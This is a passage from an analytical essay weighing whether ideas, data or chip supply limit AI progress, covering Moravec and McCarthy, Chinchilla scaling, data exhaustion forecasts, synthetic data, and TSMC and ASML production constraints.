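The test is fair for a single glance, which takes a person a tenth of a second, but less fair for longer tasks. At a millionfold slowdown, one second of thought takes nearly twelve days, a minute takes about two years, and an hour's conversation takes 114 years. Memory was also a problem. At 8 bits a point, one picture would have filled most of the PDP-10's 9.4 million bits of main memory, leaving little room for the results of each step.

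### How many tries an idea takes

Moravec could reply that a finished program can run slowly, but that researchers have to test many changes before they have one. Testing one change on thirty pictures, at 160,000 seconds each, would take 56 days, so a student with a PDP-10 to himself could test 26 changes in four years. On a machine as fast as the eye, each test would take three seconds. Moravec complained in the 1976 essay that influential people in AI treated the field like theoretical physics, as if the engineering would be trivial once they discovered the laws of intelligence. He asked where space travel would be if Goddard and von Braun had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets.

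So slow hardware does delay ideas, and the lack of a slow demonstration in 1976 doesn't show that hardware was irrelevant. But Moravec could use this reply only by giving up his claim that the solutions were known. A researcher who already had a brute-force solution could prove it with one long run, and would need thousands of quick trials only if they were still looking for one.

How much extra speed helps also depends on how well people guess. In a published exchange, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether he would dismiss most AI researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers sharing the same budget would have it by year 14. But he didn't think ten people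 could get through enough trial and error in that time. Many contributions depend on luck, he wrote, and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets". He also accepted that if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations per second, something other than hardware would hold them back. Hanson pointed out that the model didn't specify how many trials were needed or what resources each would take.

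Moravec's only figure for the number of trials was an upper limit taken from evolution, which produced human intelligence in at most 10¹⁸ "survival experiments". At three seconds each, one machine would need 95 billion years to run that many trials. Engineers have to guess far better than evolution did, and McCarthy said the field lacked good guesses.

### Neural networks had to wait

The history of neural networks is the usual objection to McCarthy's view. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, and training adjusts the connections between them. By 1989 Yann LeCun had trained one to read handwritten digits using backpropagation, an efficient way to make these adjustments. Yet most computer vision researchers ignored neural networks until 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered one called AlexNet in a contest to name the objects in photographs.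 Its error rate was 15%, against 26% for the next best entry.

McCarthy's test can be run with a program that works, AlexNet, which needs about 1.4 billion operations to classify a picture. At a million instructions a second, a PDP-10 could have performed them in about 24 minutes, plus five minutes to read the network's 60 million parameters from disk at the rate Moravec gives. So a slow demonstration was possible in 1976 and would have taken much less than two days, and McCarthy was right that speed did not rule it out.

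Finding those 60 million numbers took far more computation than using them to classify a picture. AlexNet went through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times, and training on a picture takes about three times as many operations as classifying it. The total is 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would have taken a PDP-10 more than 14,000 years. A million PDP-10s would have needed a little over five days, about the same as the five to six days Krizhevsky and his colleagues needed with two graphics processors.

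They therefore had almost the same millionfold increase that Moravec and McCarthy had argued about. The match is partly luck, since Moravec was estimating the power needed to run a brain, not to train a classifier. But it shows how both could be right about vision. This route required more power, as McCarthy had conceded it might, but that power would have been useless in 1976, because backpropagation was not yet in general use and nobody had designed a network like this one. Sutskever now argues that AI is short of ideas, but he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that people in the 1990s had pretty good ideas and only enough computing power for demonstrations too small to convince anyone.

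McCarthy never accepted that heavy computation was the answer. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a computer needs a lot of computation to match a person, its designers have not understood how to do the task efficiently. This argument is hard to refute, because every success of brute force counts as further evidence that the designers lacked understanding.

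He did make some testable predictions. He correctly predicted that chess programs would reach human level with far less computation than Deep Blue. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. He also thought that programs for the board game Go were weak because they didn't divide the board into separate fights as people do. But Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, relied on large neural networks that took in the whole board at once.

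### If the hardware is already here

Suppose McCarthy was right that a PDP-10 would be enough. A $32,000 NVIDIA B200 performs roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. By speed alone, it could run more than two billion copies of his program, but its memory would hold only about 160,000 if each needed as much as a PDP-10's main memory.

A hardware overhang exists when there is far more computing power than the best known methods can turn into intelligence. The engineer Dan Clemmensen described one in the Hanson exchange of 1998. He guessed that $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips could give a desktop computer the power of Deep Blue for tasks other than chess. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed, and the rest was "merely" a matter of programming. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg worked out the consequences in a 2010 paper, *Implications of a Software-Limited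 Singularity*.

If hardware is the constraint, people can see the first human-level machine coming by watching prices. It will be expensive and rare at first, then get cheaper over years. If an idea is the constraint, its discoverers could apply it at once to machines already built for other purposes. Even at Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a brain, $1 billion of B200s would run about 70,000 human equivalents. If the idea came ten years later and performance per dollar kept growing 49% a year, the same money would buy 54 times as much computing power.

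The size of the overhang depends on the efficiency of a method that nobody has found, so nobody can measure it in advance. Training reduces the overhang, because a program that can run on one chip may still need months on thousands of them to learn anything, as AlexNet's 24 minutes and 14,000 years suggest. The discoverers may also have to buy or rent chips that other companies are using.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes still expects a large overhang. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that the brain runs on a fairly simple learning method that nobody has yet worked out, and that a machine using it would need far less compute to train than current models do. He thinks a small team could then go from unimpressive results to superintelligence with little further research. His evidence is the brain, which raises the question of how much we can infer about machines from brains.

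### Forecasts from brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks estimates of the brain's computing power are almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) criticises the line of forecasts from Moravec to Cotra. He argues that an estimate of the brain's operations per second describes only the brain's own method, and that a machine will use a different method, which may need far more operations or far fewer. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, he notes, but nobody could have forecast the arrival of AI by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

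He doesn't deny that computing power matters. More of it lets people succeed with cruder methods, so the amount required falls as understanding grows. The date depends on when the available computing power meets that falling requirement, and nobody has a forecast of how fast understanding will grow. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would keep lowering the requirement at a steady rate. Yudkowsky objected that a trend measured within one family of methods can't be used to predict how much computing power the next family will save.

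Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the estimates were useful for setting rough bounds, even if they couldn't pinpoint a year. The bounds have held up reasonably well. A training run at the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations uses ten times the computation of a human childhood, the lowest of Cotra's reference points. But her range covered a factor of 10¹⁷, so a result outside it was unlikely.

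People who think ideas are missing often point out that the brain uses little power and learns from little data. The argument from power is weaker than it looks, because most of the difference comes from the chips. Using Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation, a 20-watt brain performs about 22 times as many operations per unit of energy as a B200, which draws about 1,000 watts. The brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours in 32 years. A training run of 10²⁵ operations on B200s at full speed uses about 1.2 million kilowatt-hours, or roughly 220 times as much. Of that factor, 22 comes from less efficient hardware and 10 from doing more operations, so a training method that needed as few operations as the brain would remove only the factor of 10.

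The difference in data is much larger. A child hears or reads very roughly 100 million words by the early teens, while the 3.8-billion-parameter model described earlier trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, about 33,000 times as many. LeCun points out that children also see, and estimates that a child's eyes deliver about as many bytes in four years as the training text of the largest language models contains. But sight can't be essential, because Helen Keller, whom Turing had already mentioned, became deaf and blind as a small child and still got an education through touch.

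Evolution may have given people a head start. In his conversation with Patel, Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because they already see so well. But Sutskever thinks the explanation fails for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If people learn even these from few examples, they probably have a better general method of learning. He also mentions the possibility that neurons do more computing than people think, which would count against his view because some of the brain's advantage would then come from hardware.

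### The age of research

Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. In the interview, published on 25 November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could reliably get better results by adding more data and compute to the same recipe. Data is finite, and he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. "So it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers," he told Patel. He thought the most basic problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said he had opinions about how to fix this but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them in detail.

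Many readers took this to mean that scaling was finished. According to The Decoder (2025), Sutskever then clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing.

LeCun went further, saying repeatedly in 2025 that larger language models would not reach human-level intelligence. That November, he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company. The company plans to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video.

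François Chollet, a former Google engineer, makes the most measurable version of the argument. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of visual puzzles to test how well a program handles problems unlike those it has seen. Language models' scores rose from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, even though the models grew enormously. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored 76%. The change of method raised scores far more in months than growth had in four years. But o3 was built on a large language model, and when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much compute on the puzzles, its score rose to 88%.

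Sutskever's own company, SSI, has since sought more hardware. He had told Patel that the $3 billion it had raised would pay for enough compute to prove its ideas. In July 2026 NVIDIA agreed to invest in SSI and give it access to its Rubin-generation machines. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reports that this should increase SSI's training capacity tenfold, and that Sutskever said he now had research worth scaling. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* relayed unconfirmed reports of a model that updates its own parameters as it reads, whereas current models' parameters stay fixed after training. If the reports are right, SSI has found a new way for models to learn and wants more compute to exploit it.

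Meanwhile, models have kept improving without any such breakthrough. In July 2025, four months before Sutskever's interview, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and their successors have gone well beyond that. In November 2026, after the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued.

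Sutskever expected models to improve, and his complaint is about how they learn, so these results don't refute him. Patel had remarked in the interview that models were already better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the past year's improvement came from scale, because the leading companies keep many of their methods secret. But the results do mean that less depends on the missing idea. Where examples are plentiful or a computer can check the answers, a model that learns inefficiently can still become very good if somebody pays for the training. A better way of learning would make such a model cheaper to train, but it would matter most for work with few examples and no quick way to check the result.

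## The case that data and knowledge are the constraint

A model that learns inefficiently needs a great many examples, and somebody has to supply them. In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat proposed supplying a program's knowledge by hand. He set out the reasoning in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) with Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Their "Knowledge Principle" was that a program must know a great deal about the world it works in to do a complex task well. If that is right, a faster computer can't make up for missing knowledge. They added that when something unexpected happens, a program must fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant subject. It would therefore need common sense as well as expertise.

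### Thirty million facts

Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. His staff wrote down common sense in formal logic, one statement at a time. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. He expected Cyc to eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading, and then to run its own scientific experiments. In 1986 he estimated that this would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that.

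Cyc grew to about 30 million statements, which took 2,000 person-years of work and cost $200 million, according to *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025). That is about 60 statements per person per working day, at just under $7 each. Lenat's upper estimate of the labour was right, but Cyc never began to learn by itself. In 2016, after 31 years, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that it was ready for commercial use. Its clients included the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, but its known commercial uses relied on ordinary expert-system methods.

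Cyc's failure is stronger evidence against typing knowledge in than against the Knowledge Principle. Lenat thought that facts like the one about the table were too obvious for anyone to publish, so a program couldn't get them from books. Language models learned them from text anyway, because people who know such facts write in ways that are consistent with them. The models also needed far more material than Cyc had. At 15 tokens each, Cyc's statements would total 450 million tokens, and the 3.8-billion-parameter model described earlier trained on more than 7,000 times as much.

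Learning from that much text takes compute, which weakens the claim that speed was not the problem. Nagle's $32 million machine of 1990 would have taken more than 1,400 years to train that model, even if every instruction did a full floating-point operation. Most of the knowledge Lenat wanted was already in libraries, but no computer of the time could have learned it this way.

### How much text a given amount of compute can use

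In 2020 and 2021 developers spent most of their extra compute on larger models and trained nearly all of them on about 300 billion tokens. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that the numbers of parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute grows. To test this, they trained a model, Chinchilla, with about as much compute as an earlier one, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). It correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in a broad set of exams, compared with 60% for Gopher.

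Their finding became known as the Chinchilla rule, which people usually shorten to 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla itself had. The researchers estimated the best balance in three ways, one of which was to fit a formula for a model's error in predicting text:

error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, and researchers fit the other constants to their training runs. The term with N is the error added by too small a model, and the term with D is the error added by too little data. Adding parameters does not reduce the D term.

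Training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a run that follows the rule, with D tokens and D/20 parameters, takes 6 × D × D/20, or 0.3 × D², operations. Using a hundred times the compute therefore requires ten times the text.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion |
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion |
| 4.8 × 10²⁸ | 20 trillion | 400 trillion |

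Suppose the world had only 58 trillion tokens of usable text, enough for a developer with 10²⁷ FLOP to train the model in the middle row. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses exponents α and β that are both about 0.35. When the exponents are equal, the best split of compute makes the two penalties equal, so each is half of the avoidable error. With more compute but no more text, the developer could shrink only the penalty for model size, so even an infinitely large model would keep half of that model's avoidable error.

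With enough new text, the developer could reach the same result by making both the model and the training set 7.2 times larger, which takes 52 times the compute. So unlimited compute without new text gives no better result than 52 times the original compute with enough new text. Epoch AI made a similar calculation for a stock of 300 trillion tokens and got a factor of about 100.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is not a fixed rule. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, cites evidence that the best ratio is lower when the data are better. Developers also exceed 20 on purpose, because a small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. This practice, called overtraining, uses up text faster. The 3.8-billion-parameter model, for example, was trained on nearly 870 tokens per parameter.

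### When public text runs out

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast when developers would be training on all the public text that people have written. In a 2024 revision, they estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of text each. At four bytes per token, and after allowing for uncertainty, this came to about 510 trillion tokens. They judged that 10% to 40% of this text would be good enough to train on once duplicates were removed, and that training on the same text several times could have the effect of up to five times as much text. Epoch AI's summary of the paper puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

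The largest training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year and had reached 10 to 15 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that compute would keep growing, that developers would follow the Chinchilla rule, and that the stock of text would grow by no more than 10% a year. They estimated that a single training run would most likely use the whole stock in 2028, with an 80% chance of this happening between 2026 and 2032. If developers overtrained their models, using five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule advises, the text would run out in 2027. At 100 times, it would have run out in 2025.

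The forecast has already changed once. The original version predicted that good text would run out by 2024, on the assumption that about half of it had to come from sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages work at least as well, and that models can be trained on the same text several times with little loss.

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At 2.4-fold growth a year, that would reach 36 trillion in 2025 and 86 trillion in 2026, still less than a third of the estimated stock. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, released in April 2025, though some of that text was machine-made. The leading American companies keep their figures secret. If their largest models are close to 100 times overtrained, those companies may already have used all the usable public text.

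Models have still improved greatly in 2026, so running out of public text, if it has happened, has not stopped progress, but it could yet slow it. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) lists a shortage of data among the reasons progress might slow or level off before 2030.

Elon Musk has claimed that AI companies have exhausted all human data, and Sutskever has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes this framing, since companies have trained mostly on the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding social media and private messages would bring the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens. But demand grows so fast that this would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half, and training on private messages would seriously violate people's privacy.

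### Making data out of compute

A developer with plenty of chips but little text can train on the same text repeatedly. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how far this goes with only 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. With the usual settings, too many passes over the text or too many parameters made the models worse, because they began to memorise the text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When the researchers raised weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual value, larger models again outperformed smaller ones. Averaging the predictions of several models trained on the same text improved results further.

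They estimate that with both changes and unlimited compute, 200 million tokens would be as useful as 5.17 times that many under the standard method. If the same factor held for the whole web, it would delay the shortage by about two years at the historical growth rate. That is far from certain, since 200 million tokens is less than a millionth of the estimated stock.

Models can also write their own training text, known as synthetic data. In 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Models can therefore produce plenty of text, but it contains what they have already learned, together with their mistakes. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained repeatedly on machine-made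 text produced text that lacked the variety of human writing, although mixing in human text helped.

Distillation, which trains one model on the output of another, works well when the other model is better. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger language model it learned from while using 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation lets a company that is behind catch up without collecting all the data again. It helps the company with the best model much less, because that company has no better model to learn from.

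Automatic checking is different because the checker adds information that the model did not have. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program tests each result, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers can therefore use compute to produce correct examples that nobody had to write. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens per attempt at a hard mathematics problem and succeeds once in 100 attempts. At two operations per parameter per token, one verified solution takes 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about a minute and a half on an NVIDIA B200 at full speed.

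The computing time needed for each solution depends on how often the model succeeds. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the same chip would take ten days to produce a solution. If it never succeeds, no amount of compute will produce one. This is partly why the method began to work only once ordinary training had made language models good enough to succeed sometimes.

It also requires a program that can check the answers, which is easy to build for games, mathematics and much of programming. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go entirely by playing against itself, and the rules of each game determined who had won. Nobody has an equally reliable program for judging a legal strategy or a history book. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider the possibility that AI progress speeds up in tasks that are easy to verify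 while a shortage of data holds it back in others.

Between these extremes, companies pay people to build the practice tasks. A training environment might be an exact copy of a shopping site, with a test of whether the model bought the right thing. Given enough compute, a model can then make any number of attempts in it, but somebody has to design another environment for each new kind of work.

### Is better software mostly better data?

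The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks most forecasters underestimate how much this kind of work has contributed to recent progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) objects to dividing progress into compute and "algorithms", a label for everything compute does not explain. He thinks most of that remainder is better data. Developers used to train on almost unfiltered web pages, but now they choose or generate text to teach the skills they want, especially those that benchmarks measure.

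Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 but performs vastly better. Qwen3 was also trained on far more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Microsoft's small Phi models are better evidence, since they improved substantially at a fixed size and amount of compute. Millidge also cites spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and as far as he can tell, most of it came from the big AI companies.

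Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, takes up the argument in a February 2026 essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, which would compound to a millionfold over the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs do not seem different enough to explain that much progress, and better data could fill part of the gap. Ho finds synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case. But some studies that tried to leave out models trained in these ways still found very fast progress, so he isn't convinced that these methods explain enough of it. He thinks another part of the gap comes from a few methods that save more compute in larger training runs.

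Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data to test directly which change matters more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in 2026, describes such an experiment with seven designs and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, while switching from the oldest design to the newest was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase.

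The two gains overlapped, so together they came to 15-fold over the period, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give. Data still contributes more whichever change one counts first, but only at this scale, a millionth of the European threshold of 10²⁵. Small models may benefit more from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste on junk. Much of the research on model design was also meant to make very large training runs possible, and a test with small runs can't measure that benefit. Most of the newer datasets are better selections from the same crawl of the web, so this source of progress has a limit.

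An earlier statistical study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), seems to point the other way. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and separated software progress into better use of parameters and better use of data. Of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3, they attribute 17% to better use of data, only 2% to better use of parameters, and the remaining 81% to larger models and training sets. If better algorithms keep getting more out of each token, a fixed stock of text will last longer. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study as a reason to think that data will not become a bottleneck.

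The study can't settle the matter, because its method doesn't separate the gains from algorithms that learn more from the same text from the gains from choosing better text. Millidge could cite the same 17% in his favour. The difference matters for future progress because a better algorithm makes all the remaining text more valuable, while better selection has less to offer once developers have found the best text. In his 2026 essay, Ho also calls the split weak evidence, since small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the estimated gain to parameters.

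### How to tell whether data binds

A developer could test whether data is its binding constraint by repeating its best training run twice, once with ten times the compute on the same data and once with the original compute and some fresh data of the same quality. If only the fresh data helped, data would be binding. Kim and colleagues saw half of this pattern in their small experiment, where a model ten times larger was barely better under the standard method. But new settings made extra compute useful again. Even a clear result at full scale could therefore mean that the developer needs a better method, as people who think ideas are missing would expect.

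Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and that it would expect the reverse if data became a bottleneck. By early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions of dollars on data, according to Ho, but AI developers had announced hundreds of billions in data centre investments. This suggests they still expected more compute to help. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a company can spend little on data when the kind it needs isn't for sale.

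Data may also limit progress in some kinds of work but not others. In that case, extra compute would keep making models better at mathematics and programming, but they would stall at jobs where no program can grade the result. A clear sign would be a model that stayed poor at such a job through several increases in compute, then improved quickly once somebody collected good examples of that work.

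## The case that chip supply and spending set the limit

AI companies spend far more on chips than on data, and for most of 2026 they could not get as many chips as they wanted. Some analysts conclude that compute limits AI progress, as Moravec believed, but that the falling price of a transistor has little effect on how much compute a company gets. That amount depends on how many chips factories can make, whether there is enough power to run them, and how much money the company can raise.

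### Price against spending

The compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Performance per dollar, as mentioned earlier, has grown 1.49-fold a year. Growth factors multiply, so they are easiest to compare by counting doublings. Fivefold growth is 2.32 doublings a year, and 1.49-fold growth is 0.58 of a doubling, a quarter of the total. If performance per dollar grew only 1.4-fold, its share would be a fifth. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, or 1.81 doublings, which accounts for the rest. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because the estimates are separate. Epoch AI puts growth in training compute at between fourfold and sixfold a year, so cheaper hardware could account for 22% to 29% of it.

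Three years of improvement at this rate would give a developer with a flat budget 3.3 times as much compute, while the actual trend gives 125 times as much. That developer would need four years to match one year of the trend.

This calculation doesn't explain why developers spent more. They might have raised their budgets more slowly if each dollar had bought no more computing power than the year before. On the other hand, the calculation overstates the contribution of cheap transistors, because better chip design also improves performance per dollar, and the logic dies account for little of an AI chip's price.

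Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work*. Its spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic has also committed up to $120.5 billion for computing from SpaceX through 2029, according to Sen in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Fourfold growth can't last long, because two more years of it would take Anthropic's spending to about $640 billion a year, more than Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft together were forecast to invest in 2026.

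### Three sources of new compute

A bigger budget helps only if there are more chips to buy. In July 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever, estimated that the leading AI companies' compute was tripling each year. He attributed a factor of 1.4 to better chips, 1.2 to new factories, and 1.8 to wafers that used to go to phones and other devices. These factors multiply to 3.02.

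Measured in doublings, more than half of the growth comes from wafers taken from other devices. That source has to run out, because AI's share of wafers can't exceed 100%. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, projects in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) that AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm wafers will rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. That is growth of about 1.4x, already less than Dwarkesh Patel's 1.8x, and going from 86% to 100% would add only another 1.16x.

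Other processes besides 3 nm also supply wafers, and phone makers are moving to 2 nm, where AI chips could later displace them again. TSMC's revenue gives a rough idea of how much phone capacity is left to take across all its processes. High-performance computing, a category somewhat broader than AI, brought in 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones 21%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. If revenue is a fair guide to capacity, taking every phone wafer would give computing a one-time supply increase of about 30%.

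Without new wafers from phones, Dwarkesh Patel's other two factors would give growth of 1.68x a year, so supply would double every 16 months instead of every seven or eight. Better chips would account for about two thirds of the remaining growth, so progress in chip technology would matter more than it does now.

A few companies can still grow faster than the total chip supply by taking chips from other users of AI, and they have already been doing so. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than Anthropic's or OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI points out that the top companies still use only part of the world's AI compute, but once they have most of it, they can grow only as fast as chip production does.

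### Lithography and logic wafers

The scarcest input has changed almost every year, partly because some are much quicker to expand than others.

| Input | When it was, or may be, scarce | Time needed to add more |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Until early 2025 | Relatively short, and other firms can help |
| Power and data centres | 2025 | Eight months to about two years |
| Memory | From the second half of 2025 | About two years for a new factory |
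| Logic wafers | 2026 and 2027 | Two to three years for a new factory |
| Lithography machines | From 2027 | ASML's new site opens in 2029 |

Chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest layers of a chip, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. In a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, worked out how many of these machines AI needs. He measures data centres by the power their chips draw.

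One gigawatt of NVIDIA's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 for memory. Each 3 nm wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about two million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt therefore needs three and a half machines working for a year. The machines cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the data centre.

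Chipmakers owned 250 to 300 EUV machines at the time of the interview, and Dylan Patel expected about 700 by the end of the decade. If all 700 were used for AI chips, they could produce 200 gigawatts' worth a year. Going from 275 machines to 700 in five years means growing 21% a year, close to Dwarkesh Patel's 1.2x for new factories.

Dylan Patel expected lithography to become the main limit in 2028 or 2029, but it may happen sooner. In April ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told shareholders that the company would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck. In October he said it would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). Jacob reports in *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* that ASML plans to ship about 85 EUV machines in 2027. The company had planned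 capacity for 110 a year by 2028 and is now trying to raise that by perhaps a dozen.

Even a large increase in ASML's output changes the total number of machines in use slowly, because chipmakers keep using the old ones. If output reached 120 machines a year in 2028 and stayed there, the world would have about 785 by the end of 2030 instead of 700, and growth would be 23% a year instead of 21%. These figures leave out improvements to the machines. ASML is also upgrading its customers' existing machines and selling faster models, which it expects to add significantly to their capacity, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply*.

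In 2026 the more immediate problem was a lack of factories. TSMC had mostly used its 3 nm process for phone and PC chips until NVIDIA, Google and Amazon moved their new AI chips to it at about the same time. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its 3 nm lines at more than 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of the year. TSMC couldn't install more equipment because it had run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free area where the machines stand.

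TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had already told investors in January that chips were scarcer than power. He said that when he asked the cloud companies about electricity, they answered that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* traces the shortage to TSMC's investment, which fell in both 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT came out. A new factory takes two to three years to build. Wei expected the $52 billion to $56 billion that TSMC planned to invest in 2026 to add almost nothing to supply that year, a little in 2027, and much more in 2028 and 2029.

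Wei was passing on what customers had told him, and customers who want more chips have a reason to say that chips are the problem. But TSMC has a good reason to check their claims, because it would be left with empty factories if they were wrong. It sent staff to inspect data centres and power projects in the United States. In October it said that demand still exceeded supply after allowing for power and customers' finances, and that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*).

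### Memory and packaging

Cancelled phones could free some logic wafers for AI. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers meant for phones in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin chips. Each of those chips would also need memory, which was just as hard to find.

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked layers of DRAM, the working memory of phones and computers. Each bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and the ratio is rising towards four. So each bit of HBM made for an AI chip leaves three or four fewer bits of ordinary DRAM for everyone else. If sales of consumer devices fell by 25%, the DRAM saved would equal nearly 80% of the year's demand for HBM, measured in bits. But the same wafers would yield only about a third as many bits of HBM, enough to meet roughly a quarter of that demand.

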